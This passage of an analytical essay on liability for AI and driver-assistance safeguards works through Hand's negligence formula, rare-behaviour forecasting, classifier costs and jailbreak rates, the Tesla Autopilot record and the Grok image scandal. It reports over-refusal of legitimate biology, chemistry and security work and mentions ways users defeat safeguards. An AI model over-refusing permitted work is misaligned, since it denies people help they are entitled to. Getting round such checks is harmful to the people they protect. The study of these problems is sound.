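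The perfection tax may be smaller than Geistfeld fears. A developer can specify that a filter should stop 99% of certain requests and argue that the occasional miss is within the specification. Geistfeld's solution also relies heavily on warnings. If a warning lowers what people expect, a developer could excuse a bad filter by admitting that it is bad. Courts that combine the two tests can reject this excuse, because consumers can reasonably expect a company to include any safeguard that is worth its cost. A second problem is that a bystander hurt by someone else's chatbot never saw the warning.

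### Putting numbers on it

Under the negligence formula, B < P × L, a developer is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Judge Learned Hand gave the formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. The burden includes money, lost usefulness and inconvenience to innocent users. Few safeguards eliminate a risk, so P should be the amount by which the safeguard *reduces* the probability. For a product with millions of users, it is easier to multiply the number of injuries prevented by the average cost of an injury.

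In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 50 million weekly users, and each week 1 in 10,000 of them makes a dangerous request. The model helps with 5% of these 5,000 requests, or 250 a week. A filter that cut this rate to 0.5% would reduce the number to 25, preventing 225 assisted requests a week.

The filter would also wrongly refuse 40,000 innocent requests a week. If each refusal costs the user $5 in wasted time and lost help, and the filter costs $500,000 a week to run, then

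B = 40,000 × $5 + $500,000 = $700,000 a week

Suppose that 1 in 100 assisted requests leads to an injury that costs $1 million. The filter then prevents

225 × 1/100 × $1,000,000 = $2,250,000 of harm a week

This is more than three times the filter's $700,000 cost, so the formula requires the filter. If only 1 in 1,000 assisted requests leads to such an injury, the filter prevents $225,000 of harm and the formula does not require it. The cost equals the harm prevented at a rate of $700,000 ÷ (225 × $1,000,000), or about 1 in 320.

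The outcome depends heavily on the injury rate, which is also the hardest number to find because someone who gets dangerous instructions may never use them, or might have found them elsewhere. The outcome also depends on the assumed $5 cost of a wrongful refusal to the user. If that cost were $50, B would be $2.5 million and the filter would fail the test even at an injury rate of 1 in 100.

The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. In the example, the developer bears $500,000 and users bear the other $200,000. Some scholars would make companies strictly liable for any harm their AI causes, arguing that defects in such opaque systems are too hard to prove. Geistfeld disputes that conclusion in another article, which LexBlog summarises, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also argues against applying strict liability to every AI harm. One difficulty is that a developer in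 the example that paid for every injury, but not for its users' wasted time, would count only its own $500,000. It would install the filter at any injury rate above 1 in 450, even though the filter would cost more than it saved at rates between 1 in 450 and 1 in 320. Losing frustrated users would make the developer count some of the cost to them, but users usually can't sue over an unanswered question as they could over an injury.

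Juries rarely work through a calculation like this, and they may react badly to a company that has put a price on its customers' injuries. The calculation is most useful inside the company before release, because it shows which numbers could change the decision.

### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers also rank precautions by how little they rely on the user. Under both the machine-safety standard ISO 12100 and Article 9 of the AI Act, the designer should first remove a hazard as far as possible, then guard against what is left, and finally tell people about the remaining risk. Removing a hazard protects even a careless person, whereas a warning works only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it.

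UpDoc, the diabetes app, uses removal: a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, so the language model has no chance to invent one. A developer can also leave out a risky feature, or keep material about nerve agents out of a model's training data. Filters are guards, and so are the systems that check whether the driver of a partly automated car is watching the road. With general chatbots, removal often destroys the benefit too, because the knowledge that makes a model useful to a pharmacist also lets it answer the man who asks about sleeping pills and whisky. Most arguments about chatbot design are therefore about guards.

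A warning can be enough if a danger remains after reasonable design and the user can avoid it. If a notice beside a draft says that some of the cited cases may not exist, a lawyer can look them up. But if the developer could cheaply check the citations against a database, the notice would not be enough. Under the Third Restatement's comments, a company that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

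Warnings also fail to protect people in danger who cannot use them, such as a child, someone in a psychotic episode or a stranger who has never opened the app. A ban in the terms of use is weaker still, because few people read it and it does little to stop someone who means to break it. Even Arnold & Porter, advising AI companies, notes that claims over warnings often depend on how visible, timely and frequent the warnings were. The firm suggests that companies consider showing warnings when risk is higher, repeating them in long sessions and adapting them for minors and parents.

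Terms of use often contain disclaimers of liability too. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that courts stopped enforcing such disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but that the disclaimers still largely protect software companies. A disclaimer may defeat a customer's claim, but it doesn't prevent injuries, and bystanders never agreed to it.

### Estimating the rates before release

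A developer has to choose safeguards before it knows exactly how people will use the new system. It can estimate the share of dangerous requests from an earlier model's logs or from a limited trial. To estimate wrongful refusals, it can run a filter that marks requests in real traffic without blocking them, and have reviewers check a sample. Medical and police records may give a rough range for the injury rate. If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even rate, the developer does not need a more exact figure.

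The developer has to test the model to find out how often it will help with a dangerous request, but a test covers far fewer requests than real use. If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. With the 5,000 dangerous requests a week in the example, that would mean up to 15 failures a week.

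Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from the same number of requests. A language model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. They call a request's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*, and use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict the riskiest ones in a large deployment. The method has five steps:

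1. Collect a set of requests, perhaps 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, p, by sending it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
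5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, n. The score that only one request in n should reach, Q(n), is given by log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b. The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood. The highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

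Suppose, again with invented figures, that the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the line gives about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer that sent each of its 1,000 test requests once would probably have seen none succeed.

Small risks also add up across requests. The chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

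If each of 100,000 requests has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. In their main test, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. Underestimates are the errors most likely to hurt someone, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But some misses were very large, and the average error in the main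 test was a factor of about 50.

Even a tenfold difference can decide whether a safeguard is worth having. If the model in the earlier example helped with 25 requests a week instead of 250, the filter would prevent a tenth as much harm and would fail the test at either injury rate. The forecasts also depend on only ten requests, and the researchers extended them by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than the step from a laboratory test to a product that receives billions of messages. They assumed that people would send the same kinds of request after release as in the laboratory test, which might not hold if a new jailbreak spread on a forum. The method also predicts only what the model will write, so the developer has to estimate separately how often anyone gets hurt.

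### What classifiers cost

A classifier here is a smaller AI system that checks what users type or what the model writes and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trains its *constitutional classifiers* on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In 2025 the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

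*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested less compute-intensive designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that needs the least computation uses a *probe*, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe checks all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a stronger classifier. Testers tried to break each design, and the team counted the attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

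| Design | Cost of screening (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, stronger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

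Anthropic reports that the final design has a computing overhead of about 1% on one of its models, which is an impressive saving. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the company's announcement implies. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, a drop of 87%, but when the researchers measured the old type of design again, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new rate also includes everything the system would have refused during a month-long silent trial, including any requests that should have been refused.

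The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would find three or four on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found a method that worked on all the forbidden questions, which is encouraging, but experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the third design in the table.

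Google and OpenAI use similar two-stage systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper about AI chips, summarises the results. A probe that passed about 8% of traffic to a larger model did better than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was making probes work on long inputs as well as short ones, which matters for people who confide in a chatbot for hours. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety checks while the model is answering to avoid delays, so a user may see some text before the check finishes.

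These results weaken the argument that screening is too expensive, at least for a large developer. If the filter in the worked example cost $50,000 a week to run instead of $500,000, B would fall to $250,000, most of it from wrongful refusals, and the break-even injury rate would fall to 1 in 900. A court could therefore require a safeguard that it would not have required a year earlier.

### Who gets refused

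An average refusal rate doesn't show how unevenly wrongful refusals are spread across users. At ChatGPT's volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 1.25 million refusals daily. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry exam questions but 26% of very hard ones. A chemistry researcher would have found it far more irritating than the average user did. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the burden depended partly on how much the developer was willing to spend.

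Anthropic accepted a much greater loss of usefulness with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it believed the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answered the blocked questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects outside tests from that period. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when the weaker model answered the questions it refused, but 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers. The harm from a wrongful refusal therefore depends largely on what the user gets instead.

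Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a broad filter because building a more precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and misuse could have been catastrophic. In Hand's formula, L was so large that even a tiny P could justify that choice. The reasoning is valid, but nobody can measure P for such an event, so a developer could use the same argument to defend almost any restriction. A good check is whether the developer narrows the filter once it can. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and reported about 85% fewer cases in which the weaker model took over on biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

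Security staff have a similar problem. Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin" in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to make sure it catches attacks. The filter therefore blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, such as testing encryption protocols, which tends to help defenders. Anthropic has started a scheme that gives verified life scientists access to other models with looser biology safeguards. Such schemes reduce the burden on people who can prove who they are, without weakening the filter for everyone else. They do less for students, amateurs and small companies that can't easily supply the proof.

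Some over-refusal is avoidable. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and with harmless biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Only the toxin difference could be due to chance. When one of a developer's models is about as cautious as another but refuses less than a fifth as many harmless requests, the developer will struggle to argue that the other model's extra refusals were necessary for safety.

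### Age prediction

A developer can also apply stricter rules only to the users who most need them. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August it has moved the minors it detects into ChatGPT for Teens, a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

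Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers lose some functions until they verify their age, according to OpenAI. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to some adults, who regarded the check as an invasion of privacy. If a service with 100 million adult users misclassified 1% of them, a million adults would have to prove their age or accept a chatbot meant for children. Misclassifying fewer adults usually means missing more teenagers, so a developer needs to know both error rates before judging whether the design is worthwhile.

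The benefit also depends on how well the teen version works. Common Sense Media tested it and found that some promised protections did not work, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. In December the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of teenagers' accounts. Harmful responses rose to 82% when its researchers disguised risky prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). Because the test was built from risky prompts, it does not show how often teenagers get harmful answers, but disguising a request is ordinary behaviour. If disguised requests get past the teen version's protections, adults put up with the errors of age prediction while teenagers get much less protection than promised.

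### Answers that help in part

A chatbot can give partial or indirect help instead of complying fully or refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give *safe completions*, which help as far as the company's safety rules allow. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intention, whereas the new method focuses on the harm the answer could do.

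This approach suits the man who asks about mixing sleeping pills and whisky, first directly and then for a novel. The chatbot could tell him that the combination can stop a person's breathing, that no amount is safe, and that a pharmacist can advise him on his prescription. He wouldn't need to prove he was writing a novel, because the answer would be enough to write the scene and would also make him safer if he had lied.

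OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor o3 on requests that could serve good or bad ends, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that it was substantially more helpful. If those gains hold in ordinary use, partial answers reduce both sides of Hand's formula, because fewer people get hurt and fewer innocent users get no help. Partial answers would then be a strong candidate for the feasible safer design that an injured person has to identify.

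Partial answers are also harder to get right than refusals. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of prompts in which the task stayed the same while the apparent intention changed from harmless to ambiguous to malicious. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently within a set. Some changed their behaviour after a minor rewording, and some gave abstract but still unsafe answers. An average safety score is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard would have protected a particular user. Either side in a lawsuit should instead test the user's actual request, along with the rewordings a person would naturally try next.

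## Testing safeguards against misuse: the record of driver assistance

Tests before release show how a safeguard handles the misuse its designers thought of. Driver-assistance systems in cars provide evidence of what happens later, when people have lived with a safeguard for months and film themselves getting around it. The longest public record concerns Autopilot, which the US carmaker Tesla released in October 2015. That record includes more than ten years of videos, several federal investigations, a recall of about two million cars and a $243 million jury verdict.

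### How a car checks the driver's attention

Tesla's Autopilot controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and keeps the car in the centre of its lane. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This is also true of the company's more capable system, which it now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

No sensor can detect whether somebody is thinking about the road, so carmakers measure behaviour that usually accompanies attention. Tesla's Autopilot originally relied on a torque sensor, which registers small turning forces on the steering wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a 2020 Tesla Model 3 responded when the sensor registered nothing for a while. A blue light flashed on the central screen, with a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't,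 the car beeped within about 15 seconds. If the driver still did nothing, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and switched off automatic steering for the rest of the trip. Nudging the wheel in time cancelled the sequence.

A torque sensor may not register a hand resting still on the wheel, but it does register a knee or a hanging weight. Some carmakers use cameras that follow the driver's eyes or head. Tesla has added a camera check too, and drivers who get too many warnings lose Full Self-Driving for a week, according to Electrek's *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*. A camera comes closer to measuring attention, although a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

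### From the first videos to the recall

Owners posted videos of themselves misusing Autopilot within a week of its release, according to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015). They took their hands off the wheel on country lanes and suburban streets, although the system was built for predictable highway driving. One driver ignored the warnings until the car swerved towards an oncoming vehicle. A Tesla spokesperson replied that the company had told customers about Autopilot's functions in release notes, the owner's manual and emails, and that drivers had to keep control. However, the videos had given Tesla notice that some owners would not keep control of the car.

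In May 2016 a driver died when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing a highway. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated and found no pattern of defects. It noted that Tesla had since added a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored the alerts lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. In its more demanding general guidance of September 2016, NHTSA warned that a system could pose an unreasonable risk if it let drivers give up control but did not account for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver would have to take it back.

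In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order changes, asked six carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of detecting an inattentive driver. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

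By 2021 people were sharing videos of Teslas driving with nobody in the driver's seat. The testing organisation Consumer Reports showed on a closed track that a Tesla would do this if there was a weight on the wheel and the seat belt was buckled. In May that year, police in California arrested a man who had been riding in the back of one.

The regulator's largest investigation found that drivers could defeat the safeguard without any such trick. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 377 in which another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

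Investigators had enough data on 109 of these frontal crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks and still weren't watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers use words like "assist".

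Tesla filed the recall in December 2023 and fixed the cars with a software update. It conceded in the filing that the existing controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and concluded that drivers had expected more of the system than it could do, which had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse had apparently played a part.

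On the day it published these findings, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that choice. Careless drivers can switch off such a safeguard, so it mostly protects people who already drive carefully.

In August 2026 Electrek, a trade site often critical of Tesla, described more clips of Tesla owners sleeping, playing video games and watching live television at the wheel. One owner had fooled the cabin camera by hanging a folded $20 bill over it, and sellers were offering devices that unlock video playback while the car is moving. The clips don't show how common such tricks are, but anyone watching can learn how to do them, as with the videos of Kia and Hyundai thefts.

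### What drivers learn in a month

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to the system. They lent 2020 Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each driver got an hour and a half of training and kept the car for a month, while cameras recorded their face, their hands and the road. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts. In about half of the alerts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel.

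| Week | First reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before its alerts escalated. They let the first alert, a blue light, come on more often but rarely let the car go on to the next one. In the seconds around these alerts, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share of time they spent on things like phones and food rose by nine points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

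It is less clear that they spent less time watching the road. Around the reminders, time spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by nine points, but time looking at the car's screen fell by eight, so the total time looking away may hardly have changed. The researchers analysed only the periods around alerts and had no comparison group driving without Autopilot. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the encouraging fall in lockouts largely reflects that person's behaviour.

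IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a companion study, provides some of the missing comparison. It covers 29 people who drove a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, whose cars had newer software and a different attention reminder, did not, but its drivers were still distracted more than 30% of the time. Volvo changed the software during the study and the researchers changed how they recruited people, so the results don't show whether the new reminder helped.

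If Tesla had tested its reminders on new users for only a week, it would have overestimated how often serious lapses happen in later use and underestimated how often brief ones do, because serious lapses became rarer over time and brief ones more common. A longer test could also have made the reminders look more effective than they were if Tesla counted only escalated warnings. These fell by 64%, but partly because drivers got better at nudging the wheel.

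A safeguard's own alerts are therefore a poor measure of whether it works. The MIT cameras were useful because they provided a record of drivers' behaviour that didn't depend on the sensor the drivers had learned to satisfy. Any test of a safeguard needs a similar independent check and has to follow the same people until they are no longer beginners. Even a month may be too short, since Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether behaviour had settled by week 4.

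Drivers did respond to the reminders within seconds, and the threat of a lockout seems to have deterred long lapses. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the alerts earlier and escalating them faster. They also suggest taking into account how often a driver has already triggered the alerts, which might have made a difference to George McGee.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. The car displayed a message that it would not brake while his foot was on the pedal, but it kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed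 Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted fault from the start. "I dropped my phone and looked down", he told the police. He later testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely and react to stop signs, and that he could have stopped if he had looked up. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that the company had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had not monitored drivers closely enough. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on where he crashed. The plaintiffs' experts said General Motors already had a system, Super Cruise, that worked only on approved roads.

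The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also noted that McGee had struck out 23 times for inattention in three months of owning the car. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already struck out once and was one chime away from doing so again. Tesla had recorded all this, but the rule did not count earlier strikeouts after a restart. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the 2023 recall update would "probably" have prevented the crash, because it would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot.

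Causation was the weakest part of the case. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that people run that stop sign in ordinary cars too. But Florida law requires only that a defect be a substantial cause of an injury, not the sole or main one. Judge Beth Bloom sent the design claim to a jury in June 2025 because she found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent.

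In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla, as described in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share came to

$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $43 million

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. These make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million, so the total depends more on how the jury saw Tesla's conduct than on the company's share of the blame. Before the trial, Bloom had ruled that the evidence allowed jurors to conclude that Tesla had pursued profit with "reckless disregard of human life", as NPR (2025) reported.

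Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $130 million. News outlets had reported no decision by early December 2026.

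Few other juries have considered the same questions. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Since *Benavides*, it has settled several cases shortly before trial. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the latest settlement in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). That case concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. The terms are secret, so the settlements show that Tesla wants to avoid juries but not that its design was at fault.

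### Tesla's defence

Tesla argues that it told drivers plainly what to do, and in its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Drivers have to turn on automatic steering in the settings before they can first use it. Each time they engage it, they see a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, and the manual warns that ignoring the instructions could cause death. These warnings are a good answer to the claim that drivers couldn't have known their job, but a weaker answer to a claim about the system's design, because Tesla's own records showed that McGee had ignored warnings dozens of times.

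Some drivers also defeat the system on purpose, and it would be unreasonable to expect a carmaker to stop all of them. In July 2026 the NTSB reported on a Tesla driver who had crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. He had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee's case was less clear-cut because he had pressed his pedal no more than a fifth of the way and Autopilot was still steering.

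Tesla's supporters add that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented McGee's crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the three features that the plaintiffs said were missing: a limit on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber objects that none was standard at the time and that the braking feature could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. False stops are a real drawback, but only of the braking feature. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have caused them, and General Motors had shown that such a restriction was feasible.

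Tesla also says that Autopilot makes driving safer, and its safety report shows its cars traveling far more miles per crash with Autopilot than without it. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Some severe crashes are also missing because the car had no phone signal or the impact broke its antenna. Tesla's figures are therefore a poor match for national statistics that include minor crashes. The undercounting matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with one another.

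The mix of roads is a problem for both comparisons. People use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Suppose that cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every 1 million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles are on highways, then

Autopilot: 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.325 crashes per million miles

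Without it: 0.3 ÷ 4 + 0.7 ÷ 1 = 0.775 crashes per million miles

Autopilot would look more than twice as safe even if it prevented no crashes. Critics' numbers can be just as misleading. Electrek cites a record 207 crashes in one month involving Tesla's two systems, but that count could have risen because more people were using the systems.

Better statistics would not settle whether the design was defective. A court applying the risk-utility test compares Autopilot with a safer version of Autopilot, not with a car without Autopilot. Even if the system prevented more crashes than it caused, Tesla could be liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard that would have prevented additional crashes.

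### Which lessons carry over to chatbots

People learn how a safeguard behaves, and this is the lesson from driver assistance that carries over best. Regular chatbot users find out which words bring up a refusal or a crisis hotline, much as the Tesla drivers found out how long they could ignore a flashing light. If fewer users trigger a self-harm filter in their second month, they may be feeling better, or they may have learned to phrase things differently. The developer can tell which only by following the same users over time and having someone review a sample of conversations that the filter did not flag.

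McGee could clear his strikeouts by putting the car in Park, and a chatbot user can often get a similar reset by opening a new chat. A safeguard that checks each conversation separately will miss someone who has made the same dangerous request in 23 of them. Counting these requests across an account would catch this, but the developer would have to keep and analyse more of what people say in private.

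Developers can also learn from Tesla, whose software allowed uses that its manual ruled out. A chatbot has the same gap if its terms rule out medical advice but it answers any question about doses. The chatbot's gap is harder to close because a carmaker can use a map to tell a highway from a country road, while a chatbot usually has no reliable way to tell a nurse from someone planning an overdose.

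Lockouts are less suitable for chatbots than for driver assistance. A driver locked out of Autopilot can still drive the car, but locking someone out of a chatbot could leave them alone in a crisis, just as ending the conversation could. A lockout makes more sense for users who keep trying to get instructions for hurting other people.

Evidence from chatbots will also be harder to interpret. A crashed car often holds a record of its speed, pedal positions and camera footage, from which investigators can work out, for example, that the driver had five seconds to react. A chatbot's logs contain every word of a conversation but not what else was happening in the user's life, so it is much harder to say whether a different answer would have prevented a suicide. Carmakers also have to report crashes involving driver assistance to the US regulator, NHTSA, and 510 of the 956 crashes it reviewed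 came from those reports. Without them, NHTSA would have had much more trouble showing that the misuse was a pattern and not limited to a few reckless drivers filming themselves.

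## Image generators and sexual images of real people

Tesla had years to watch drivers get around Autopilot's checks, but xAI had only days to watch users misuse its chatbot, Grok. xAI was founded by Elon Musk and is now part of his company SpaceX. Grok is built into X, the social network that Musk also controls. Around the turn of 2026, users publicly asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did so on a huge scale. The EU responded by banning AI systems that make such images. The ban can apply even to a tool built for something else, if its provider should have foreseen the misuse and did not guard against it properly.

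### From editing feature to public trend

Shortly before Christmas 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok, including pictures other people had posted. Users could also reply to someone's photo with instructions for Grok, which then posted the edited image as a public reply. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that people used this to make images that undressed children and put them in sexual positions, and that some images showed children suffering physical harm. On 2 January, Reuters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them.

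Several groups tried to estimate the total. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. Software picked out the sexualised images, and staff checked those that seemed to show children. They found 101 of these, which gives

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000 images

Sampling error alone gives the estimate of 23,000 a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. By the same method, the centre estimated about three million sexualised images of people of any age. Vergnolle calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material and treats the number as a minimum, but the centre's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear and underwear, so some of these images may have been legal. The centre also did not examine users' requests, so its figures don't show how many images were edits made without the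 consent of the person shown.

Euronews (2026) reports about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January. This matches a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed 24 hours of posts from Grok's account. The centre's figure of three million works out at about 11,400 an hour. The two counts cover different periods and sort images differently, so a gap of this size is unsurprising, and both rates are very high for a single tool.

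### What xAI could have expected

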